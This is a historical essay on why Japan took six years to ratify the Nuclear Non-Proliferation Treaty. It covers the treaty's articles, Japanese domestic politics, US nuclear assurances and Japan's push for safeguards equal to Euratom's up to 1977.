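# Japan's delayed ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the terms it obtained

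## What the treaty asked of Japan, and the dispute over why it joined

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. By 2007 it had 190 parties, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-proliferation*, and India, Pakistan and Israel were the only United Nations members that had not joined. Japan signed on 3 February 1970, after nearly a hundred other states. Its signature stated an intention to join, but the treaty did not bind Japan until it ratified on 8 June 1976.

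Japan took six years and four months to ratify the treaty after signing it, although it had already renounced nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 confined its nuclear activities to peaceful purposes. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them in. The Diet's lower house endorsed these "three non-nuclear principles" in November 1971; *我が国の取組み* ("Japan's efforts"), a handbook chapter from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), contains the text of the resolution. But Japan could undo these commitments on its own, more easily than it could change a treaty. The Diet could amend the law, and successive governments declined to turn the principles into statute. The principles remain policy today, although Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in October 2026 that there was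 "still room for discussion" about their wording in Japan's security documents, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

### The exchange, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sorts states into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however large its industry.

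Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, and not to seek help in making them. The ban covers only the devices, so a state may still own uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them. Japan's government insisted on this reading in the statement it issued on signing.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that inspects civil nuclear programmes, and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Operators account for their material, inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, and seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The aim is to detect the diversion of material to weapons, since inspectors have no power to stop it by force.

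Three details of Article III matter for Japan. First, states may conclude their safeguards agreement with the IAEA alone or jointly. The joint option suited the members of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which ran its own inspections, but Japan had no such group to join and feared worse treatment. Second, exporters may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. Third, a state that ratifies late must start negotiating with the IAEA by the day it ratifies, and the agreement must enter into force within eighteen months after talks begin.

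In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and the parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. A state has this right only as long as it keeps its promises about weapons. The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that bring a civil programme closest to a bomb, so states disagreed about whether the right covered them.

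The nuclear-weapon states have lighter and vaguer obligations. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal Japanese Foreign Ministry paper arguing for ratification, called the NPT "an unequal Treaty" and defended it as the best one available.

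Article VIII required a review conference, where parties could raise complaints, five years after the treaty entered into force, and allowed for others at five-year intervals. Japanese officials said the provision was included because Japan had insisted on it. But Japan had not yet ratified the treaty when the first conference met in May 1975, so it had to attend as a signatory without a vote. At the 2026 conference, Japan's delegate marked fifty years since the country's ratification (Kunimitsu, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Dr. KUNIMITSU Ayano, State Minister for Foreign Affairs*). That conference closed without an agreed final document.

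Finally, Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give its reasons to the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council, but the decision is its own. The treaty's first term was 25 years, and the parties did not extend it indefinitely until May 1995. In 1970, Japan was therefore considering a 25-year commitment that it could leave in an emergency. In 1975, the Foreign Ministry told those who did not want to give up the freedom to acquire nuclear weapons that Japan could withdraw if it ever found that it could not protect itself without them.

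### Reactor fuel and why it worries inspectors

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily and sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent. An enrichment plant raises the proportion by repeatedly separating the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Weapons generally need about 90 per cent, which the same process can reach, and enriching uranium to reactor grade already takes well over half of the separating work. A country with such a plant is therefore considerably closer to being able to make a weapon, even if it has only ever produced fuel.

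Inside a working reactor, some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. In a reprocessing plant, operators cut up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium chemically. They can then make it into new reactor fuel. This appeals to a country that imports its energy because it turns the waste from foreign fuel into a domestic supply. But separated plutonium can also be used in a bomb, without any enrichment. Although inspectors can measure and monitor a stockpile, they may have little time to raise the alarm if its owner decides to use it for weapons.

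Toki, in *Sixty Years After the Nuclear Devastation, Japan's Role in the NPT*, repeats a common story that Japan refused to sign the treaty until the United States promised not to interfere with its pursuit of independent reprocessing. The Japanese papers give this story little support. In its signing statement, the government demanded in general terms that no peaceful activity be restricted merely because it could also be used to make weapons, but it did not claim any American promise. The Foreign Ministry's paper of January 1975, which argued for ratification, does not mention reprocessing either. A private assurance might have been left out of both documents, but officials trying to persuade a sceptical party would have had good reason to mention it.

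### Japan's position around 1970

Japan relied for its defence on its security treaty with the United States, which placed it under the "nuclear umbrella", the American commitment to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. It also relied on the United States for most of its enriched uranium. Japan had little oil and gas of its own and was building up nuclear power, and in 1975 the Foreign Ministry expected that dependence to grow. When the Diet approved ratification, President Gerald Ford described Japan's peaceful nuclear programme as one of the most extensive in the world and called the approval "a singularly important event in the life of the treaty" in his *Statement on the Japanese Diet's Approval for Ratification* (1976).

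The IAEA already applied safeguards to almost all of Japan's nuclear material, through nuclear co-operation agreements such as those Japan had with the United States, Britain and Canada. These safeguards were conditions of particular purchases. Under the NPT, Japan would have a general treaty obligation to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, including any it might one day produce for itself.

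To ratify the treaty, a Japanese government had to win over its own party, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which governed throughout the period, before it went to parliament. *Recent Intraparty Dynamics in the Predominance of the Japanese Executive Branch* (Park, 2025) describes how the Cabinet generally submits a bill only after the governing party has approved it, and the party's members must then vote for it. The bill traditionally needs approval first from the specialist divisions of the party's Policy Research Council, then from that council's board, and finally from the party's General Council.

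The NPT followed a similar route in April 1975, with some additional steps. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *NPT Issue (Briefing of Minister Miyazawa's Visit to the United States)* (1975) describes Foreign Minister Kiichi Miyazawa reporting to the heads of four party bodies: the research commissions on foreign affairs and on national security, and the divisions for foreign affairs and for science and technology. A joint meeting four days later was to settle the party's policy. According to the ministry's *The NPT Issue (Views of LDP leaders)* (1975), the head of the Policy Research Council told officials that he then hoped to get a decision from the General Council on 22 April. A determined minority could delay the treaty at any of these steps, out of public view. The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) recounts that Japanese diplomats had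 pointed to splits within the party in 1973, when they persuaded Washington to drop a promise of ratification from a joint statement.

The formal procedure was simpler. Under the constitutional clauses reproduced in the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and Centre for International Law's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of Japan* (2012), the Cabinet concludes treaties but must obtain the Diet's approval. The lower house's decision stands if the upper house, the House of Councillors, rejects a treaty and the two houses cannot agree, or if the upper house takes no final action within thirty days. In 1976 the upper house voted 26 days after the lower, so this rule did not apply.

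### From China's bomb to the safeguards agreement

The parliamentary dates below come from *数原孝憲大使手書きメモ*, the published notebooks of Kazuhara, the diplomat who ran the Foreign Ministry's disarmament office from January 1975 to July 1976. The dates for the safeguards agreement come from the IAEA's *Country Factsheets Japan*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1964 | China explodes its first nuclear device |
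| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| 3 February 1970 | Japan signs |
| 5 March 1970 | The treaty enters into force |
| 1972 | Japan and the IAEA begin preliminary talks on safeguards |
| November 1973 | The IAEA agrees in principle to inspect Japan as it does Euratom, if Japan builds up its own inspection system |
| May 1974 | India explodes a nuclear device |
| 24 January 1975 | Prime Minister Takeo Miki announces his intention to ratify |
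| 25 April 1975 | The Cabinet submits the treaty to the Diet |
| 19 June and 17 December 1975 | The Diet twice carries the treaty over to a later session |
| 28 April 1976 | The House of Representatives approves it |
| 24 May 1976 | The House of Councillors approves it |
| 8 June 1976 | Japan ratifies |
| 4 March 1977 | Japan and the IAEA sign their safeguards agreement |
| 2 December 1977 | The safeguards agreement enters into force |

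JAEA attributes the six years to debate in the Diet and to diplomacy over the concerns Japan had raised on signing: disarmament, the security of states without nuclear weapons, and equality in the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Members of the Diet questioned ministers about the treaty from the start, but for more than five of those years it had not been submitted for their approval. Most of the delay came from the government, the ruling party and the talks in Vienna. Japan ratified the treaty nine months before it signed its safeguards agreement. That agreement took effect six days before the deadline, if the eighteen months allowed by Article III are counted from the day of ratification.

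### The two explanations

According to the *benefits explanation*, Japan joined because the treaty and its associated terms offered gains, including inspections on a par with Western Europe's and easier access to foreign nuclear technology. On this view, Japan delayed ratification until it had secured enough of these gains.

According to the *dependence explanation*, Japan joined because it relied on the United States for defence and fuel too heavily to refuse. On this view, ratification was delayed because Japan's leaders needed time to persuade their divided party to accept the treaty.

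In August 1974 Japanese Foreign Ministry officials drew up a table of the competing arguments, *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974), which contains material for both views. The arguments for joining included an end to suspicions that Japan meant to acquire nuclear weapons, and the nuclear industry's view that it needed the treaty for international co-operation. The arguments against included the loss of freedom of action, the leakage of industrial secrets to inspectors, and the charge, mainly from the Communist Party, that the treaty would perpetuate Japan's "subordination to the United States".

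Fuel is the hardest item to classify as either a benefit of joining or a pressure to join. The nuclear industry thought membership would make supplies more secure. Nozawa, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, replied that Japan had no need to worry about fuel even if it stayed out. The officials noted that since 1971 American enrichment contracts had allowed Washington to end deliveries unilaterally if they became incompatible with its own NPT obligations, and that a side letter confirmed this applied to Japan.

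## From China's bomb to a conditional signature, 1964 to 1970

Japan had American nuclear protection more than three years before the NPT opened for signature. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, and the following January Prime Minister Satō, two months into his term, went to Washington to learn what the United States would do if China attacked Japan. Akiyama (2017), in *America's Nuclear Nonproliferation Order and Japan-US Relations*, describes a split in Japanese opinion over whether American protection could be trusted. One camp trusted it because Chinese missiles could not reach the United States, so a president could retaliate calmly. The other feared that the United States, being out of range, would stay out of the war to save itself.

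Satō had already hinted to the Americans that Japan might build its own bomb to counter China. Akiyama judges that Satō did not mean it, because he thought public opinion ruled out a Japanese weapon and saw American protection as the realistic choice. But the hint would have reminded Washington what a refusal might lead to, and American officials were already worried that the Chinese test would prompt Japan to start a weapons programme.

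Satō met President Lyndon Johnson on 12 and 13 January 1965. When Johnson asked for his views, Satō accepted the offer of nuclear protection. Takeo Miki, then secretary-general of the LDP, also attended, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Meetings With the Prime Minister of Japan* (1965). As foreign minister in 1967, Miki put many of Japan's requests about the treaty to the Americans, and he was prime minister when Japan ratified it.

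Satō went further with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, asking the United States to use nuclear weapons against China immediately if war broke out between China and Japan, and remarking that it could do so from the sea. These details come from files the Foreign Ministry released in December 2008. *Sato wanted U.S. ready to nuke China* (Japan Times Weekly, 2008) describes this as a request for readiness to strike first, whereas *Motives behind release of documents on "nuclear retaliation"* (Namba, 2009) describes it as a request for retaliation. The two descriptions are compatible if Satō wanted a nuclear response to any Chinese attack, including a conventional one.

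Satō took home a spoken promise. When he returned to Washington in November 1967, he reminded Johnson of his assurance that the United States would defend Japan "against any form of attack" and asked him to repeat it, explaining that the Emperor had stressed Japan's security to him before the trip. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson replied that the United States was committed and would honour the commitment as long as he was president. He added that Satō had probably seen the difficulties America faced under its defence pact for Southeast Asia. Johnson left office fourteen months later. The security treaty remained in force, but it did not mention nuclear weapons.

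Washington gave its assurance in 1965, before the drafting requests and well before Japan signed the NPT, so the assurance cannot have been a reward for joining. Under the dependence explanation, then, it could have influenced Japan's decision only through the risk of losing it.

### Renouncing the bomb and studying it

Satō stated the three non-nuclear principles in 1967, while the Diet was discussing the return of the Ogasawara islands, which the United States had governed since the war. According to JAEA, he offered the principles as a guarantee that the islands would be as free of nuclear weapons as the mainland. In the same answer, he told members that he was responsible for working out how to keep Japan safe under those principles. The government's solution became the "four nuclear principles", which Akiyama lists: the three non-nuclear principles (counted as one), reliance on American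 nuclear deterrence, peaceful use of nuclear energy, and nuclear disarmament. Japan's policy thus combined renouncing nuclear weapons with relying on American ones. Ota (2018), in *Conceptual Twist of Japanese Nuclear Policy*, calls the resulting performance by conservative governments a "Nuclear Kabuki Play".

The third principle, against letting nuclear weapons into Japan, was hard to reconcile with Satō's remark to McNamara about operations from the sea. The government cited a 1960 exchange of notes that required the United States to consult Japan before any major change in the equipment of its forces there. Ministers told the Diet that Japan would always refuse if Washington asked to bring in nuclear weapons. Nakatani (2019), in *The Development of US Extended Nuclear Deterrence over Japan*, finds that American forces had plans to put nuclear weapons on the Japanese mainland but never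 carried them out, and protected Japan mainly with submarines and other distant forces. He attributes this arrangement chiefly to public hostility to nuclear weapons, which American leaders also had to take into account.

Between 1968 and 1970 a small group of scholars secretly studied whether Japan could and should build nuclear weapons. They worked for the Cabinet Research Office, the prime minister's intelligence staff. Their first report, in September 1968, covered technology, cost and organisation. They found that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, but that a usable force, with missiles to carry the bombs, would be a far larger undertaking. In the second report, in January 1970, they advised against building nuclear weapons on strategic and diplomatic grounds. They argued that an arsenal would alarm Japan's neighbours and isolate the country, and that its crowded cities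 would leave it acutely vulnerable in a nuclear exchange. This report came a month before Japan signed the NPT, too late to have shaped the terms Japan had been requesting since 1966, but it gave ministers little reason to regret giving up nuclear weapons. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun made the study public in 1994.

Foreign Ministry planners were less definitive. In a September 1969 paper, they recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical capacity to make them, whether or not it joined the NPT. A government that took this advice would care a lot about what the treaty allowed in civil laboratories and fuel plants.

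### Japan's requests during the drafting

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT, and Japan had to lobby from outside because it had no seat on the Geneva committee where they negotiated it. In October 1969 the Japanese Foreign Ministry's disarmament office drew up *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a list of what Japan had asked for, when and from whom.

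Japan's approaches to the United States began on 28 December 1966, when Ambassador Takeuchi went to William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Miki spoke to the American ambassador in Tokyo on 7 January 1967, and Takeuchi returned to Foster on 13 February. In these first three approaches, the Japanese raised disarmament, the security of states without nuclear weapons, the alliance with the United States, and the rules for reviewing, amending and leaving the treaty. They did not raise civil nuclear energy until April. The table compares Japan's requests with the treaty's articles as given in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

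| Japan's request | First raised | Final text | Did Japan get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commitment by nuclear-weapon states to disarm, later a promise of "every effort" towards a treaty disposing of stockpiles | December 1966; April 1967 | Article VI promises negotiation in good faith; only the preamble mentions stockpiles | In part |
| No interference with the US–Japan security treaty | December 1966 | No clause on alliances | Yes, by silence |
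| Regular review conferences | December 1966 | Article VIII: one after five years, others at five-year intervals if a majority asks | Yes |
| Measures to protect states without nuclear weapons, such as a UN resolution | January 1967 | No such article; Security Council Resolution 255 followed in June 1968 | Outside the treaty |
| No special privileges for nuclear-weapon states over amendments | January 1967 | Article VIII gives them a veto, but also gives one to every member of the IAEA's board | In part |
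| A right to withdraw | February 1967 | Article X | Yes |
| Protection for peaceful nuclear activities in the main text | April 1967 | Article IV | Yes |
| Safeguards in nuclear-weapon states too | April 1967 | Article III binds only the others | No |
| An exemption for peaceful explosive devices, if anyone could tell them from weapons | April 1967 | Articles I and II cover all nuclear explosive devices | No |
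| Access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | April 1967 | Article V | Mostly |
| Safeguards on nuclear material and not on facilities as such | September 1967 | Article III applies them to material | Yes |
| Safeguards that do not impede economic and technical development | September 1967 | Article III | Yes |

The officials were too generous in concluding that Japan had won everything except equal safeguards. They saw considerable success even on safeguards, because the United States and Britain had announced in December 1967 that they would voluntarily accept inspection of nuclear activities unrelated to their national security. But by the officials' own account, Japan had also failed to obtain the exemption for peaceful explosives, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. On disarmament, Japan had asked for a promise to make every effort towards a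 treaty and received a promise to negotiate. The officials were also writing four months before Japan signed, when a long list of successes would help to justify signing.

A match between a Japanese request and the final text does not prove that Japan caused the wording. The withdrawal clause closely follows the one in the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Mexico and others had the provision on peaceful explosions moved into the main text, and the disarmament office acknowledged that other countries had also pressed for Article VI.

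Japan has a better claim to credit for the review conferences. Its diplomats asked for them five times between December 1966 and April 1967. When a draft treaty then provided for only one conference, after five years, two Japanese ambassadors asked the Americans on 16 September 1967, and the Soviets two days later, for further conferences every five years if a majority of parties wanted them. Article VIII provides for this. But the officials recorded in 1969 that Sweden and others had made similar demands after Japan did. Foreign Minister Kiichi Aichi gave Japan more of the credit in March 1970, when he told a Diet committee that its views had particularly prevailed in the passages on the disarmament duty and the five-yearly reviews. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's 1975 claim, mentioned earlier, left out the other countries. The evidence suggests that Japan asked early and repeatedly for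 review conferences, and that other states helped to secure them.

Neither reprocessing nor parity with Euratom, the demand that would later hold up ratification, appears on the list. Japan made that demand publicly on 10 May 1968, when Ambassador Tsuruoka addressed the United Nations. Australia's mission cabled excerpts of the speech to its Department of External Affairs (1968). Tsuruoka said that Japan understood the treaty to mean safeguards "of identical standards" for all non-nuclear-weapon states, including those under a regional system, by which he meant Euratom. He also asked for simpler and more mechanised inspection, and for freer international trade in nuclear materials once they were under safeguards.

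Tsuruoka spent most of the speech arguing that the draft divided responsibilities unfairly between states with and without nuclear weapons, though he said Japan supported the spirit of the treaty. He said that states without nuclear weapons were giving up the right to defend themselves with such weapons for at least 25 years, without knowing whether all five nuclear powers would join. He welcomed the proposed Security Council resolution on helping victims of nuclear attack, but said it would not remove these states' fears.

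Tsuruoka then gave Japan's reading of the ban on explosive devices. He said the restriction should lapse if science ever made it possible to distinguish peaceful devices from weapons, the exemption Japan had failed to get into the text. He also said the ban covered only devices meant to release a great deal of nuclear energy within microseconds, with shock waves. It therefore did not apply to fusion reactors or "fast critical assemblies", the experimental rigs scientists use to design reactors running on plutonium. This was the closest he came to discussing the fuel cycle in the cabled excerpts, and he was defending research, not a right to separate plutonium from spent fuel.

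### Shimoda's case for waiting

Japan had still not signed the treaty a year after it opened for signature. In July 1969 it had just joined the Geneva disarmament committee, and some in Tokyo argued that it should sign, perhaps when the foreign minister or Satō visited the United States that autumn. But Takeso Shimoda, the ambassador in Washington, set out the case for waiting in a top secret cable of 10 July, *Issues concerning the Signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shimoda, 1969).

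Shimoda began with the American position. The NPT was a product of the Johnson administration, and Richard Nixon, president since January, seemed less attached to it. Nixon had reportedly told the West German chancellor that he hoped West Germany would sign but would not press it to. Johnson's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had tried to persuade Miki to sign. Rusk's successor, William Rogers, did not raise the subject when Japan's foreign minister visited, and left it to the head of the disarmament agency to mention it briefly. Shimoda thought that if Washington did start to press, Japan could answer that it needed more time because China had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had not committed itself either. The private advice Nixon later gave Satō suggests that Shimoda had judged the new president correctly.

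Shimoda wanted Japan to withhold its signature to make the existing nuclear powers disarm. He did not want to keep a Japanese bomb in reserve, and said so. He argued that Washington and Moscow had two motives for the NPT: to keep their exclusive status, and to prevent the chaos of many nuclear-armed states. Once Japan and West Germany signed, only the first motive would remain, and he thought it "too naive" to expect disarmament after that. If the two countries stayed out, he expected their economies to grow while the cost of nuclear arsenals weakened some of the nuclear powers. Japan and West Germany could then one day use their wealth and nuclear potential to bargain for the abolition of nuclear weapons. He therefore wanted Japan to move cautiously and in step with West Germany.

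Part of this depended on Shimoda's confident forecast that the Soviet Union would never ratify until West Germany had signed and ratified. The forecast soon proved wrong. The NPT needed Soviet ratification to enter into force, and it took effect on 5 March 1970, when West Germany had signed but was still five years from ratifying. In 1975 the Foreign Ministry identified a weakness in his larger plan. Hardly anyone believed that Japan would build a bomb, so its freedom to do so gave it little bargaining power, while staying out of the treaty created distrust that undercut its calls for disarmament.

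Shimoda's best evidence that waiting had helped Japan was its seat on the committee in Geneva. He thought the Soviet Union had made a large concession by admitting Japan as a representative of the "free world", paired with Mongolia for the communist side. He wrote that neither superpower would have pushed so forcefully for a country that had signed at the outset. He cited no American or Soviet official in support, and the other new members are evidence against this. Mongolia had signed the NPT on the day it opened. Of the six more states that joined the committee later that summer, Hungary, Morocco, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia had signed, while Argentina and Pakistan had not. West Germany, the other important hold-out, did not get a seat until 1975, although its claim was weaker because it was outside the United Nations until 1973.

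A state did not need to hold out to get a seat, and Japan's economy, by then the second largest in the non-communist world, was a sufficient reason to include it. Shimoda may still have been right to suspect that Moscow meant the seat as an inducement to sign, and Japan did sign seven months later. If so, holding out helped, but the benefit came only once. Shimoda doubted that the Soviet Union would give Japan's voice as much weight after it had signed, and he wanted to keep the signature as leverage in the dispute over the Northern Territories, the islands north of Hokkaido that Soviet forces had occupied in 1945.

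### Was the signature the price of Okinawa?

The United States had governed Okinawa and the rest of the Ryukyu islands since 1945, and their return was Satō's main aim in foreign policy. In November 1969 Nixon agreed to hand them back in 1972. Japan signed the NPT about ten weeks after this agreement. One could infer from the timing that Satō agreed to sign in exchange for the islands.

American records from two years earlier suggest that Washington wanted something else in return for the islands. On 14 November 1967 McNamara told Satō that the islands were bound to revert to Japan and that the bases were the open question. Japan would have to let American forces fight from Okinawa and perhaps keep nuclear weapons there, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting. Satō said that Japan had no intention of making nuclear weapons, but neither man brought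 up the NPT. The next day Johnson talked to Satō mostly about money. He wanted Japan to put $200 million into a development fund for Asia, buy $500 million of American securities and supply television sets for schools in South Vietnam. Johnson told Satō that he could defend the return of the Ogasawara islands at home only if Japan was ready to take on more responsibilities.

The bases remained the central issue in 1969. Along with the public agreement, Nixon and Satō signed a secret minute that would let the United States bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency. This met McNamara's earlier request but was hard to reconcile with the third non-nuclear principle.

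In his cable, Shimoda wrote that Japan had no need to hurry its signature for the sake of Okinawa. He would hardly have written this unless colleagues thought otherwise, so the idea of a link did circulate in Tokyo. But his embassy was the best placed to know of an American demand, and he advised that there was none. Satō's visit to Washington in November was the obvious occasion for an exchange, yet he secured Okinawa's return without having signed the treaty. The United States returned the islands in May 1972, four years before Japan ratified. Satō may well have expected a signature to please the Americans, but neither the 1967 conversations nor Shimoda's cable records a bargain.

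### The signature and its conditions

West Germany signed on 28 November 1969, so Japan could no longer wait alongside it, as Shimoda had wanted. Some cautious people in Japan still wanted to delay, objecting that the treaty lacked clear guarantees on disarmament and security, treated civil nuclear industries unequally, lasted too long, and did not include China or France. According to JAEA, the government went ahead because so many states had already signed that Japan's absence might lead others to suspect it wanted nuclear weapons. Ministers also believed they could press Japan's views more effectively by signing before the treaty took effect.

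Signing before the treaty entered into force also had a procedural advantage. Under Article IX, a state that missed that deadline could join only by accession, a single step that would bind it at once. By signing on 3 February 1970, a month before the deadline, Japan could show good intentions while leaving the binding decision for later. Two weeks afterwards, Satō told the Diet that the government had signed but would ask members to deliberate fully on ratification.

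In a statement issued with its signature, the government first supported the spirit of the treaty and called it a first step towards nuclear disarmament. It then listed the matters Japan would pay close attention to when it came to ratify, under separate headings for disarmament and security and for peaceful uses.

The government said that nuclear-weapon states must take concrete disarmament measures under Article VI. It said the treaty's discrimination in their favour had to end eventually with the abolition of their weapons, and that until then their special status gave them special responsibilities. It also said France and China should join soon and meanwhile do nothing contrary to the treaty's purpose.

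On security, Japan insisted that nuclear-weapon states must not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. It attached importance to the American, British and Soviet declaration that they would seek immediate Security Council action to help a victim of nuclear aggression, and asked for further effective measures. Until it ratified the treaty, Japan would watch how the disarmament talks and the Council's resolution fared, and would keep examining "other" questions of national interest, a phrase that could cover almost any reason to delay. The government also noted the right to withdraw from the treaty.

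The section on peaceful uses makes the most specific demands. Japan's safeguards agreement with the IAEA must not be substantially less favourable than those of other states, whether those states negotiated alone or jointly. Inspectors should use each country's own control system as far as possible, keep their procedures simple and protect industrial secrets. The new safeguards should replace those in Japan's existing co-operation agreements, and states under inspection should not bear an unfair share of the cost.

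The government's statement mentions the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium to spent fuel and back, only once, to say that safeguards should apply at its key points. It does not use the word "reprocessing". The closest passage is the general demand, mentioned earlier, that peaceful activities not be restricted because of their possible military use. The government extended this demand to transfers of information, materials and equipment. That wording would protect both reprocessing and enrichment plants, but it was Japan's own reading of the treaty and did not bind any supplier.

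The three conditions also differed in force. Japan could not measure whether the superpowers were disarming sincerely enough or whether a Security Council resolution had made Japan safer, and it set no threshold for either. Diplomats could, however, write equal safeguards into an agreement and compare it clause by clause with Euratom's. This was also the only condition that the government expressly tied to the start of ratification procedures, which it would not begin until it had taken full account of how the IAEA proposed to treat Japan.

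## Winning the same inspections as Western Europe, 1970 to 1977

By the early 1970s Euratom had been inspecting civil nuclear plants in Western Europe for more than a decade. The NPT required the IAEA to check the same plants in every Euratom member state without nuclear weapons. To avoid duplicating inspections, the IAEA could rely partly on Euratom's work. A West German fuel factory would then be inspected mainly by Euratom and would face less IAEA inspection than a Japanese competitor.

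Japan accepted foreign inspectors, who already visited its plants under its nuclear co-operation agreements, but it objected to having more of them than Western Europe. In a plant that processes nuclear material in bulk, inspectors measure what comes in and goes out, and from time to time they check everything inside, which can interrupt production. They also learn the plant's layout and how material moves through it, and some come from countries whose companies sell the same products. With more visits than its competitors, Japanese industry would lose more working time and run a greater risk of losing trade secrets.

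In *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, a guide he wrote in 1973 as an IAEA official, Fischer explains how a second inspectorate saves the IAEA work. A plant's operator constantly samples the material flowing through it. Euratom's inspectors ask for some of these samples to check the operator's reports, and the IAEA then takes duplicates of some of Euratom's samples. If the results match, the IAEA has evidence that both the operator and Euratom are measuring correctly, and it needs far fewer samples than it would on its own. Fischer describes this as a "thin" layer of sampling on top of a "fatter" one. The method works only if the inspectors choose samples at random and the IAEA can check the measurements for itself.

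### Giving up equality with the nuclear powers

Japan originally wanted the nuclear powers to accept inspections too. It asked for this in April 1967, during the drafting of the treaty, and again in 1969, according to declassified diplomatic papers described by The Japan Times. The IAEA's position was that only states without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections, and the United States strongly resisted any change. Japan then dropped this demand and kept its less ambitious one, for the same treatment as Euratom. Ambassador Tsuruoka had already called for identical standards at the United Nations the year before.

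European Community officials carried out Euratom's inspections, although the newspaper attributes them to individual member states. This difference weakened Japan's case. A West German plant received inspectors from an organisation that West Germany did not control, whereas Japan was asking the IAEA to place similar trust in a government inspecting plants in its own country.

In December 1967, the United States and Britain had offered a partial substitute for equal treatment by volunteering to accept inspection of nuclear activities unrelated to their national security. The inspections could do little to limit their arsenals, since both countries could keep making weapons in the plants they excluded. The main value of the inspections was commercial, because American and British companies would bear some of the same costs as their Japanese and West German competitors.

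In November 1972 the United States formally proposed to the IAEA that American plants be inspected. According to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's January 1975 paper, the United States did so on the understanding that Japan and West Germany would accept equivalent inspections under the NPT. Japan was therefore unlikely to see American plants inspected before it committed itself.

The United States and Britain were still negotiating with the IAEA in January 1975, and neither had an agreement in force when Japan ratified the NPT. Britain's took effect in August 1978 and the American one in December 1980. The European Commission (1979) reported that the detailed arrangements for Britain had the same structure as those for Euratom's members without nuclear weapons, but that the rules for calculating the amount of inspection were completely different. The American and British offers to accept inspections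 helped Japanese ministers answer the charge of commercial discrimination, but fell well short of what Japan had wanted in 1969. Both countries could still exclude plants for security reasons, and their acceptance of inspections was voluntary, while Japan's would be compulsory.

### The model agreement and the Euratom precedent

In 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a committee to advise on standard terms for safeguards agreements under the NPT. The Board approved the terms in June 1971, and they became the model for agreements with states that had no nuclear weapons. The IAEA published them as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

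The model agreement met most of the practical demands that Japan had made when it signed the treaty. It requires the IAEA to protect industrial secrets and to ask only for the information it needs. A government can insist that inspectors study sensitive designs on its territory instead of taking the documents to Vienna, and it can object to individual inspectors. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points", where they can make key measurements or check seals and cameras. A state can also ask the IAEA to draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive process and account for the material that crosses it. The new safeguards can replace those under a state's earlier agreements, and the IAEA pays for its own inspections in its member states.

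In January 1975 the Foreign Ministry wrote that the model "fully reflects Japan's position". The ministry was arguing for ratification at the time, but comparing the model with Japan's signing statement largely supports this claim. Any state could get these terms by joining the treaty, so they were not a reward for delaying ratification.

The model also requires each state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA must make full use of this system and, when deciding how much to inspect, consider how effective the system is and how independent it is of the plant operators. A state with good controls could therefore expect fewer inspections, but the model sets no figure for the reduction. It also lacks the detailed procedure that Euratom's members wanted for two inspectorates to work together.

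Like Japan, the five Euratom members joining the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states (Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) had made their ratification depend on a satisfactory safeguards agreement. According to Fischer, talks with the IAEA began in November 1971 and produced a text in July 1972, after seven rounds. Denmark and Ireland, which joined Euratom in January 1973, already had their own agreements with the IAEA, which the new one would replace when it entered into force. Fischer reported that the new agreement would cover more than half of the nuclear power plants then in states without nuclear weapons. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, predicted that it would influence other industrial countries.

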